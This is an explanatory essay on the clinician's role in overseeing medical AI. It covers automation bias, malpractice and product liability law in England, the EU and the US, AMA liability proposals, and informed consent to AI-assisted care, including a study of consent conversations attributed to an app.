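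Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that doctors are poorly prepared to catch AI errors and often won't be there to do it. He told Michigan Law that if a tool could do work that normally needs an ophthalmologist, requiring an ophthalmologist to double-check it would make it useless in places that have no ophthalmologist. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes his remedies. For now, he recommends that regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear and limited roles. In the longer term, he recommends that developers test AI systems with minimal clinical oversight and that experts audit random samples of the systems' work.

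The critics agree on the problem more than on the solution. Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI to be one input in clinical deliberation, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and institutions to bear more of the liability. But deliberation takes time, which they report clinicians lack. Price's plan saves that time, but it requires a machine good enough to work with little supervision and hospitals that can afford audits. His plan looks more realistic for frequent, narrow tasks such as reading eye scans, while discussion may be worth the time for rare, complicated decisions.

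### What effective review would take

Van de Sande and colleagues propose four conditions for a review that protects patients, according to Duke Health's *Comment*. The clinician must understand the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. Mr. Doyle's nurse would need to know that the software can't take pain into account, have a few minutes at his bedside, be allowed to dismiss the alert without a doctor's permission, and have a button that stops the order. The EU's AI Act already covers part of this. Staff who oversee a high-risk system must have the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable.

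Meeting these sensible conditions doesn't guarantee that a review will work. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment were free to reject the AI's answers, but most didn't report that it had broken down.

There is little evidence that training helps. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training and still scored lower with flawed advice. Training may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. KAUST credits an "AI literacy intervention" in a different trial with a gain of 27.5 percentage points. But that trial's registry entry, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), states that every participant would be trained and that the trial would compare doctors with and without ChatGPT. The gain therefore measures the benefit of having ChatGPT, not of the training.

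The case for unaided practice rests mostly on experience in aviation rather than medical trials. Cognitive forcing, a related idea, makes clinicians commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This didn't help in the heart-sound experiment. In the final stage, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers suggest that answering first might still preserve diagnostic skill, which a single session can't measure.

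There is better evidence for changing the interface. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

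Three other language models produced the rating, so machines did part of the checking and directed the doctors' attention to the suspicious cases. This may be the most practical use of a clinician's limited time. But if all the models made the same mistake, the check would fail, and a green light might make the doctor even less likely to notice the error.

Neely suggests that hospitals test their own reviewers by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would be safe only if someone removed the missed errors before they reached patients. The test also needs enough errors. If reviewers catch 25 of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%, so a hospital couldn't be sure that it exceeds the 38% in the example. If they catch 100 of 200, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%. The hospital would also have to count the correct outputs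 that reviewers wrongly rejected. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of AI systems in clinical use, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after its launch. Some of those hospitals may have had one and not mentioned it.

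## How liability keeps a clinician in the loop

Clinicians miss many machine errors, but when a missed error harms a patient, the clinician is usually the easiest person to sue. That gives software companies a reason to leave the final decision to clinicians, whether or not their review makes patients safer.

### What an injured patient has to prove

Most claims over medical care are for negligence. Suppose Mr. Doyle's doctor dismisses the sepsis alert, his antibiotics start six hours late and his kidneys fail. To win compensation, he has to prove four things:

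- **Duty:** The doctor owed him reasonable care. Nobody is likely to dispute this between a doctor and her own patient.
- **Breach:** She fell short of the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician. A decision can turn out wrong without being a breach.
- **Causation:** Her breach caused the kidney failure.
- **Harm:** He suffered an injury that the law compensates.

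Causation can be the hardest of these to prove. In England, the patient has to show that the delay probably caused his injury, with a chance above 50%. If 20% of patients like him lose their kidneys even with prompt treatment, and 30% do with late treatment, then 20 of every 30 who lose their kidneys after late treatment would have lost them anyway. The chance that the delay caused his injury is only one in three, so he loses. On this reasoning, he can win only if the delay more than doubled his risk. Some US states, however, compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

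Mr. Doyle could also sue the software's maker under product liability law. He would have to show that a defect in the product harmed him, but not that anyone was careless. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes several obstacles to such a claim in England and Wales. Finding the defect in opaque software can require expensive experts. The law dates from 1987, and software supplied without hardware doesn't appear to count as a product. Courts judge a product as it was when the maker supplied it, which leaves out later updates. The maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

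A patient's claim against the maker is even harder to win when a clinician has the final say. The patient has to show that the faulty output changed the doctor's decision, and the maker can reply that the doctor would have decided the same way without it. A claim against the doctor doesn't require that proof. American law also helps makers because a drug or device manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient.

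Doctors seldom pay the damages themselves. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence, so a patient who sues a hospital doctor can collect from the hospital, which has the money to pay. But the hospital pays on this basis only if the court finds the doctor at fault. The patient can also sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training on the software, though Lawton and colleagues consider a claim against the individual doctor easier to establish.

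### Liable for following, liable for overriding

In *The BMJ*'s thyroid case, a doctor disagrees with an AI tool's warning of cancer and could face a claim whichever way she decides. If she follows the tool and a surgeon operates needlessly, the patient may be left with a damaged voice or need hormone tablets for life. The patient can then argue that a competent doctor would have trusted her own reading. If she overrides the tool and it was right, the patient's lawyers will have a written record of the warning she rejected.

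A claim over a missed cancer can be harder to win than one over needless surgery. Many thyroid cancers grow slowly, so a delay of some months might not change the outcome, and the patient then couldn't prove that the delay caused harm. Needless surgery causes an obvious injury. The doctor may still worry more about the written warning, because it makes her mistake look so avoidable. She could often protect herself by ordering a needle biopsy, so fear of a claim adds to the pressure for extra tests.

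Under the test English courts take from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A thyroid specialist who overrides the AI is therefore unlikely to be found negligent if respected colleagues would do the same for defensible reasons.

That protection could weaken as the machines improve. Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law will require its use in some areas of diagnosis. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) warns doctors that the standard of care may come to include AI. There is some precedent for this in England, where the court in the 1999 case *Marriott* was prepared to find it indefensible not to refer a patient for available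 diagnostic technology, even though the chance of serious harm was small.

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Amelie Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues against Froomkin that a doctor who declines to defer to a better-performing machine is not automatically negligent. Negligence depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, and a doctor can't tell from a high average score whether the machine is right about the patient in front of her. The average can also be high even when the machine performs worse for minorities.

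According to Berz, a doctor has a duty to use or follow AI only if her institution has validated and endorsed the tool and she has enough information to make an informed judgment. Some of that information must be available before anyone adopts the tool, and some must come with each output so that she can interpret it. If the hospital in the thyroid case had simply switched on a tool that displayed "probable cancer" without explanation, the tool's accuracy alone would not oblige the doctor to follow it.

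This seems right for a single unexplained output, but it is less convincing for a tool that has beaten doctors by a wide margin on the hospital's own patients, because doctors already rely on many drugs and tests without fully understanding how they work. Berz's condition of institutional endorsement matters most in such a case. Once a hospital or a national guideline directs doctors to use a tool, ignoring it without a reason starts to look like a breach of duty. English courts already treat clinical guidelines as strong evidence of reasonable practice, from which a doctor may depart if she can explain why.

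Behind these tests is a weighing of the size of a risk, the seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the social value of the activity. Berz stresses that English courts don't treat this as a formula. American lawyers sometimes do, following a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent for skipping a precaution if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

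In an invented example, a machine errs once in 1,000 outputs, and one error in ten would do £500,000 of harm. A doctor who catches half the errors prevents an average of £25 of harm per check. If a check costs £10 of her time, she should make it. But at the 15.8% detection rate that junior clinicians achieved in one recent experiment, a check prevents only about £8 of harm, so she could reasonably skip it. A legal duty to check makes sense only if clinicians catch enough errors, and a court will rarely have figures on how many they catch.

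### How mock jurors respond

In the United States, juries decide many of the malpractice claims that reach trial, so researchers have tested how the public judges such cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 adults stories in which an AI system advised a doctor on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly reduce the doctor's risk.

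In a study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge a radiologist more harshly for missing something an AI had found. Their 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed version, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and about 73% did when an AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, participants were not significantly less likely to side with the patient than when the radiologist had worked without AI.

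These results suggest that a doctor who makes a mistake gets little legal protection if the AI made the same one, but is much more likely to be found liable if the AI was right. But when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell back to about 49%. Good records of false alarms may therefore help a hospital defend a doctor who dismissed a correct one.

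Participants in such studies read a short story and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Most claims settle before a trial, and in England a judge, not a jury, hears patients' claims. The experiments are still useful evidence about the pressure on American doctors, whose lawyers have to guess what a jury would do before deciding whether to settle. The results also fit the finding by Nyilasy and colleagues that people hold a human more responsible for a shared error when the other team member is an AI.

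### Licences that leave the decision to the doctor

Developers can use contracts to leave medical decisions to doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court considered such a contract in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a wrongful-death case about software that screened for heart abnormalities. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

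Patients don't sign the licence, so it can't waive their rights as a consent form might. But developers can use it to argue that they never undertook to make medical decisions and that someone else had the duty to make them carefully. If other courts accept this argument, a few lines of text could protect developers even when doctors follow their software almost every time. The sentence in the licence specifies who may decide, but it is little evidence of whether the doctor had the time or information to decide differently.

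The ruling binds only Alabama's courts, and courts elsewhere may be moving in the other direction. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. His comment covered more than medicine, where a licensed professional stands between the company and the person harmed.

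Other contract terms change who pays after a claim. Under an indemnification clause, a hospital may agree to cover a vendor's losses if a patient sues the vendor, so the hospital could end up paying for a judgment against the vendor. Michelle Mello, who teaches law and medicine at Stanford, advises hospitals to negotiate. According to Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), she thinks vendors are eager enough to sell, often in exchange for patient data, that hospitals can insist they carry a fair share of liability. A large university hospital can probably do this, but a small clinic that buys a standard package has less bargaining power.

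Mello also expects tools with a person in the loop to bring more liability for hospitals and clinicians, because a patient can connect the error to how the person used the tool. She predicts that a poor, opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers will struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. A hospital that thought only about lawsuits would then prefer the worse product.

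Courts have a partial remedy for missing records. Berz argues that English case law already lets a judge draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information in its control. If Mr. Doyle's hospital couldn't say which version of the software had produced his alert, or what data it had used, the court could assume that the missing records would have helped him. Following Mello's advice to document the exact version of every tool they deploy would protect hospitals in such cases, as well as help with safety.

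### The clinician as a liability sink

Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink" because she absorbs legal blame for a system she didn't design and can't fully understand, much as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. Their example is software that recommends when a patient with diabetes should start insulin. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation may make her doubt her own assessment. If she accepts a bad recommendation, she can be blamed for it because she made the final decision.

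Some compare the clinician in the loop to the driver of a partly automated car who has agreed to take over whenever necessary. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, so the driver was formally in charge at the moment of the crash but had no time to prevent it. Most clinical decisions allow more time. The closer parallel is a doctor who must approve hundreds of outputs and has time to check any one of them, but not all.

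Besides financial harm, clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Lawton and colleagues note that learning from the error often helps them recover, but if nobody can explain the error, a doctor can learn little from it except to stop using the machine. Lawton, the lead author, runs clinical AI at an English hospital trust and declares himself "a potential liability sink".

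The usual argument for holding clinicians liable is that they are often best placed to catch the error. A long-standing idea in the economics of law is to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm with the least expense and effort. If a patient tells his doctor that an antibiotic once closed up his throat, and she approves it because the software proposed it, she could have prevented the harm with a moment's thought. The developer could not have prevented it, because the allergy was never in the record. Protecting doctors from liability in such cases would remove one reason for them to listen to patients.

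The same reasoning makes the developer responsible when the fault is in the training data. No doctor can discover from 20 patients that a model works badly for one ethnic group, but the developer can test for it before release. US anti-discrimination rules nonetheless require doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to a document on AI principles from the American Medical Association (AMA), which opposed the rules when they were proposed. For a single doctor, this might mean little more than asking the hospital whether anyone has tested the tool on patients like hers.

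The liability-sink argument is strongest where the clinician couldn't have known that the output was wrong, and where her hospital required her to use the tool. It is weak where she had the information she needed to find the correct answer. But experiments on automation bias show that clinicians miss even errors they have the knowledge to catch. Blaming a doctor for a lapse that most of her colleagues would share may be lawful, but it is unlikely to prevent similar lapses.

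Smith and Fotheringham, lawyers cited by Lawton and colleagues, propose that clinicians and developers share the cost of liability by pooling the risk. At present, an English doctor who loses a case can seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 law, but she first has to establish that the developer is liable, which raises the same problems of product liability. The developer may also have excluded such claims in its contract.

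Lawton and colleagues prefer software that predicts outcomes instead of recommending a treatment. Rather than recommend starting insulin, it could predict the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and doctor and patient would discuss the options. The doctor would still be liable for the decision, but she would have made it herself. This would suit a diabetes clinic better than a ward at night, where a doctor with five minutes to decide on Mr. Doyle's antibiotics may want a recommendation. She can also misread predictions.

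### Rules that require or reward human review

Regulation, like liability, encourages keeping a clinician in the loop. Under NHS guidance in England, a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it, even when supported by AI. Most other rules are less direct, and several require only that a human be able to intervene.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of these. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article does not require a doctor to approve every output. Software that ordered Mr. Doyle's blood tests by itself could comply if a trained staff member could monitor it and cancel the order.

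The article was not yet binding on AI in medical devices at the start of December 2026. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the start date for devices that need an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed regulating medical devices mainly through their own legislation, so that the Act's high-risk rules would apply less directly.

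US law rewards human review by exempting some software from regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software escapes if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
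- It lets her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition makes a clinician's judgment valuable to a developer even before any patient has been harmed, because an exempt product needs no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lawton and colleagues observe more generally that software presented as support for clinicians reaches the market faster and more cheaply than software that makes diagnoses. But the condition only requires that the software let clinicians review the reasons for its recommendations, so a product can qualify even if most doctors accept them without looking at the reasons.

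The FDA recognised part of this problem in its 2022 guidance, which kept software for time-critical decisions outside the exemption, partly because people under pressure rely more on machines. The agency gave sepsis alerts as an example of software it would regulate. In January 2026 it relaxed other parts of the guidance, notably for software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. It is now considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, according to Bettelheim, though much of the AI in healthcare isn't legally a device.

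State laws on insurance go further and require a human decision. An insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment can matter as much as a doctor's order, because the patient may have to go without it. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make those decisions. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent judgment.

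A physician can sign a decision without reading the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Arizona's wording addresses this problem more directly than a rule that only requires a physician to decide, but an inspector would need to see how long the reviews took and how often the reviewer disagreed with the software. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to the plans that large American employers fund themselves, which cover tens of millions of people.

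Doctors have pressed for these rules. The AMA's 2024 priorities for state laws included the question of when a physician must intervene in an insurer's use of AI. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies saying that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, in both treatment and coverage decisions. The delegates also want standards for decision-support software, such as requiring it to show its evidence, as Pierce (2026) reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

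### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes the developer much easier to sue. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The directive removes most of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues found in England and Wales, but it will not apply there.

| Obstacle for the patient in England and Wales | Position under the EU directive |
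|---|---|
| Software without hardware may not be a product | Software is a product, including AI, however the maker supplies it |
| Courts ignore changes made after supply | The maker answers for faulty updates, and for missing safety updates, while it controls the product |
| The patient has to find the defect in an opaque system | A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses |
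| Complexity makes proof very expensive | A court can presume a defect or causation if proof is excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely |
| The maker can plead the state of knowledge at the time | The defence remains, though countries may restrict it |

Under a further provision, a maker can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so a licence like the one in Alabama would protect it less. Under another, the maker can't reduce what it owes the patient on the ground that somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm. If defective software recommends the wrong drug and a doctor carelessly approves it, the patient can claim the full amount from the maker, which may then try to recover a share from the doctor or hospital.

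The patient still has to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The maker can argue that nobody should expect a warning system to be right every time, especially one it sold as advice for professionals to check. Keeping a doctor in the loop may support that argument, but it no longer makes her the default defendant.

A patient who wants to prove carelessness gets less help. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which dealt with fault-based claims, so these claims remain under each country's ordinary negligence law. The proposal treated cases where a clinician acts on an AI's advice as posing no special difficulty. Berz thinks this overlooked a real problem, because doctors can't easily question a recommendation that rests on a misleading pattern in data they have never seen.

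### American doctors' proposals to shift liability

The AMA is trying to move liability in the same direction by other means. In 2025 it told the US government that worry about liability was making doctors hesitant to adopt AI, and it asked for limits on doctors' responsibility for a system's errors. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

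In November the AMA went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Claims would go to the manufacturer or vendor instead. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be liable for harmful errors that resulted. AI companies would have to disclose their products' limitations and performance, and carry enough insurance to pay claims.

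In the AMA's examples, a doctor has little chance to intervene. A triage system might underrate how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing. Another system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor might have no way to check what it used. The case for protecting her in these situations is good, and it is stronger if her hospital required her to use the system.

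The phrase "as intended" could remove much of the protection, depending on how legislators define it. Developers usually intend doctors to verify the output. If the label requires doctors to check every recommendation, one who misses an error has arguably not used the product as intended and so loses the protection. Legislators could avoid this by making liability depend on whether a competent doctor with the same time and information would have noticed the error. Negligence courts already apply a similar test, so the main benefit might come from making developers and hospitals easier to sue.

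The AMA's policies are also in some tension. In June it wanted physicians to oversee AI wherever it affects care, and in November it wanted to relieve them of liability for many of the AI's errors. Both positions are reasonable if oversight is limited to decisions that doctors can assess. If doctors must review everything but are liable for very little, patients will pay for reviews that nobody has a strong reason to do well.

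Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, on the grounds that opaque systems make flaws hard to find. This would save hospitals some money, but a vendor, unlike the hospital, may not be able to see what happened to patients afterwards. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

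## How consent keeps a clinician in the loop

A doctor who treats a patient with perfect skill can still be liable if she does it without his informed consent. Even if her decisions weren't negligent, he must have had a fair chance to decide for himself. Someone therefore has to talk to him, and the law has so far assumed that this will be a clinician.

Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) list the usual conditions for valid consent to treatment in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*. The patient must have capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision. He must also receive the relevant information, understand it, choose freely and be able to communicate his choice. Before Mr. Doyle agrees to antibiotics, he should know why the doctor suspects sepsis, how the drug may help or harm him, and what might happen if he refuses or waits for more tests.

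### What a doctor has to disclose

Courts use two main tests of how much a doctor must tell a patient. The professional-practice test requires her to disclose what a reasonable doctor would. The patient-centred test requires her to disclose "material" information, meaning anything a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. US states divide roughly evenly between the two (Cohen, 2020, *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*). Some states also limit the duty to surgery and other invasive procedures, so it might not cover Mr. Doyle's antibiotics.

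The UK moved to a patient-centred test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk, partly because she thought women told of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose material risks, including any that they know, or should know, would matter to the particular patient.

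Suppose Mr. Doyle tunes pianos for a living and the proposed antibiotic occasionally damages hearing. If doctors don't usually mention such a small risk, the professional-practice test may not require his doctor to. The patient-centred test in *Montgomery* would require her to do so if she knew about his work, but she is unlikely to know unless she asks. This test makes conversation more important because a standard leaflet can't cover what matters to each patient.

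AI raises three separate questions about consent: whether doctors must tell patients about it, whether patients may refuse it, and whether a human must obtain the consent. A hospital could, for instance, tell every patient about its sepsis software without letting any of them opt out.

### Whether doctors must tell patients about AI

Cohen imagines a surgeon who recommends removing a man's cancerous prostate instead of monitoring the tumour. She explains the risks of impotence and incontinence, but doesn't tell him that she based her recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his records. Cohen concludes that in most such cases the surgeon would not be liable under US law. Doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients without describing any of it to the patient, and a court would probably treat the AI as another such source.

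Cohen looks for exceptions by comparing the use of AI with older cases. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), two surgeons operated on a patient who had asked for a different one, and New Jersey's Supreme Court held that he had a right to know who would operate. By analogy, the case for disclosure is stronger when the doctor adopts the AI's output automatically, because the machine has in effect replaced the person the patient chose. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), California's Supreme Court required doctors to disclose financial interests that might affect their judgment. That comparison fits best if a hospital adopted the AI to cut costs. He also thinks a doctor could be liable if she falsely denied using AI when a patient asked.

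The law had changed little five years later. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that case law is limited and that consent doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

The best argument against Cohen's conclusion is that many patients say they care whether AI shaped a recommendation. If knowing this would change how a reasonable patient thinks about the recommendation, then AI's role is material under the patient-centred test. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article, adds the argument that medical AI probably encodes centuries of unequal care, and that not telling people of colour about it would itself be unjust.

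Even if a court accepted that the use of AI was material, a patient suing in the US would also have to show that an undisclosed risk came about and that he, or a prudent person in his position, would have chosen differently if told. If Mr. Doyle had an allergic reaction to an antibiotic that software had recommended, the harm would come from a risk of the drug, which his doctor may well have mentioned. He would struggle to prove that hearing about the software would have made a prudent person refuse the drug, so the ethical case for telling patients is stronger than the legal one.

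Recent work mostly favours telling patients about some uses of AI and not others. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Michelle Mello and colleagues argue that disclosing every tool is impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, propose a rule that a hospital could apply. Patients should be told individually when a chatbot talks to them, or when software estimates their own risk or ranks their treatments, but need not be when it corrects the grammar of an approved leaflet. By that standard, somebody should tell Mr. Doyle, in a sentence, that software estimated his risk of sepsis.

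In the focus groups in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists often wanted patients to be told at the point of care when AI was used, especially for diagnoses and treatment plans. Physicians worried that this would overwhelm patients and add paperwork. One bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. That comparison is a good argument against notices about trivial uses, but a weak one when a system influences whether to operate at all.

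Telling patients about a tool can also become a substitute for making it safe. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, want bioethicists to separate questions of autonomy from questions of benefit and justice. A patient who signs a form about a poorly tested model doesn't improve the model and cannot test it himself.

### What patients say they want

Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) collects figures from the US surveys that Mello and colleagues rely on. Sixty percent of adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be told when it was used in their care. The 60% figure is from a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 adults in December 2022, weeks after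 ChatGPT's release, so opinion may have changed since.

Smaller studies explain some of the unease. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) questioned 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with a minority or marginalised group. The participants were cautiously optimistic, but all 20 feared some harm, such as worse care, bias or loss of autonomy. The researchers chose participants for the range of their views, so the study can't show how common each fear is.

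These answers show that patients want to know about AI, but they are much weaker evidence of what patients would do with the information. Someone may want to be told and still accept the treatment. A survey could test materiality more directly by offering people the same treatment with and without the disclosure and counting how many change their minds.

### Whether patients may refuse AI

Mr. Doyle can refuse antibiotics for any reason or none, as long as he has capacity. It is less clear whether he can accept the antibiotics but refuse the software's part in choosing them. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They gave three grounds: the doctor's role in helping patients form and act on their own values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and reasonable concern about what AI will do to society.

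Lastly, a patient may refuse because he objects to helping a technology spread, much as he may object to a treatment for religious reasons. This ground is the most distinctive because it would support a refusal even if the AI were fair, transparent and more accurate than the doctor. But a treatment enters his body, whereas the software may only inform his doctor's thinking, and patients have never had a general right to decide which books their doctors consult.

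Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, accept that patients don't have an unlimited right to control a clinician's reasoning aids. They distinguish a request to stop using AI from a demand that the hospital provide an equivalent service without it. The request to stop has considerable force, especially if the patient doesn't want their data sent to an outside company or belongs to a group nobody has tested the model on. The demand for an equivalent service is harder to justify because it takes staff and money from other patients.

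A hospital could probably agree not to put Mr. Doyle's case into a chatbot. Switching off his sepsis alert would be harder if nurses now rely on it to decide whom to see first, because he might then get less attention. Temsah and colleagues would have staff explain such consequences neutrally and record the agreement. Clinicians who routinely work with AI may lose skills, so a right to refuse it is of little use unless the hospital keeps doctors who can manage without it.

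### Explaining a recommendation nobody understands

One argument for a human role is that a patient can't weigh a recommendation unless someone can tell him why it suits him. That requires understanding both him and the recommendation, so consent needs a clinician who does. An opaque model threatens this argument because the clinician may not understand the recommendation either. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025) say in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* that opacity makes it harder both to inform the patient and to take account of his preferences.

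Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Cohen contrasts aspirin with a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A patient would want to know if his doctor had consulted the toy, because the doctor would have no reason to believe it. She does have reason to believe aspirin works, and for most drugs that reason is trust in the regulator rather than her own reading of the trials. Whether a model is more like aspirin or the toy depends on how well it has been tested.

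The comparison with aspirin shows that a doctor can reasonably rely on an opaque model, but it is less helpful for deciding what to tell the patient. Trials of aspirin measured its benefits and harms, so a doctor can describe those without knowing how the drug works. A model's accuracy figure doesn't show what surgery will do to a man with prostate cancer. His surgeon can learn that from studies of the operation, but she may be unable to explain why the model recommends surgery in his case.

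If the surgeon would have recommended surgery without the model, she can give the patient her own reasons. If the model changed her mind, she should say so and tell him how well it has performed on patients like him. He can still consent if the model is opaque, but part of an honest explanation is then that she doesn't know why it recommended surgery. A leaflet could give the model's track record just as well, but the surgeon can also explain how each option would affect his life and notice if he has misunderstood.

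Patients can also do more than consent or refuse. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that they should be "fellow workers" who help interpret a system's output. If the doctor tells Mr. Doyle that his fast pulse contributed to the alert, he can tell her that he has just struggled back from the bathroom. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, also suggest basing the law's response on shared decision-making.

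### Machines that hold the conversation

Consent conversations led by clinicians usually set a low standard for machines to beat. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of 550 UK surgeons in which 49% finished consent discussions in 10 minutes or less. Staff often seek consent on the morning of the operation and may delegate the task to a junior doctor who doesn't know the procedure well.

Allen and colleagues tested how the public would see a machine in this role by showing 376 UK adults a conversation about gallbladder surgery. Everyone read the same GPT-4-written transcript, but the researchers attributed it to a surgeon, a junior doctor or an app called Consent-GPT.

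| Who supposedly held the conversation | Agreed that consent was valid | Would be satisfied with the process | Support for suing over a complication nobody mentioned (median, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% | 75 |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% | 71 |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% | 81 |

Most participants in the experiment accepted consent through the app as valid, but far fewer would have been happy with it. They preferred the versions with a human, even though the app was available for two weeks and the humans for only 10 minutes. In every version the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating, so the experiment didn't test consent by machine alone. No participant was over 60, though many surgical patients are.

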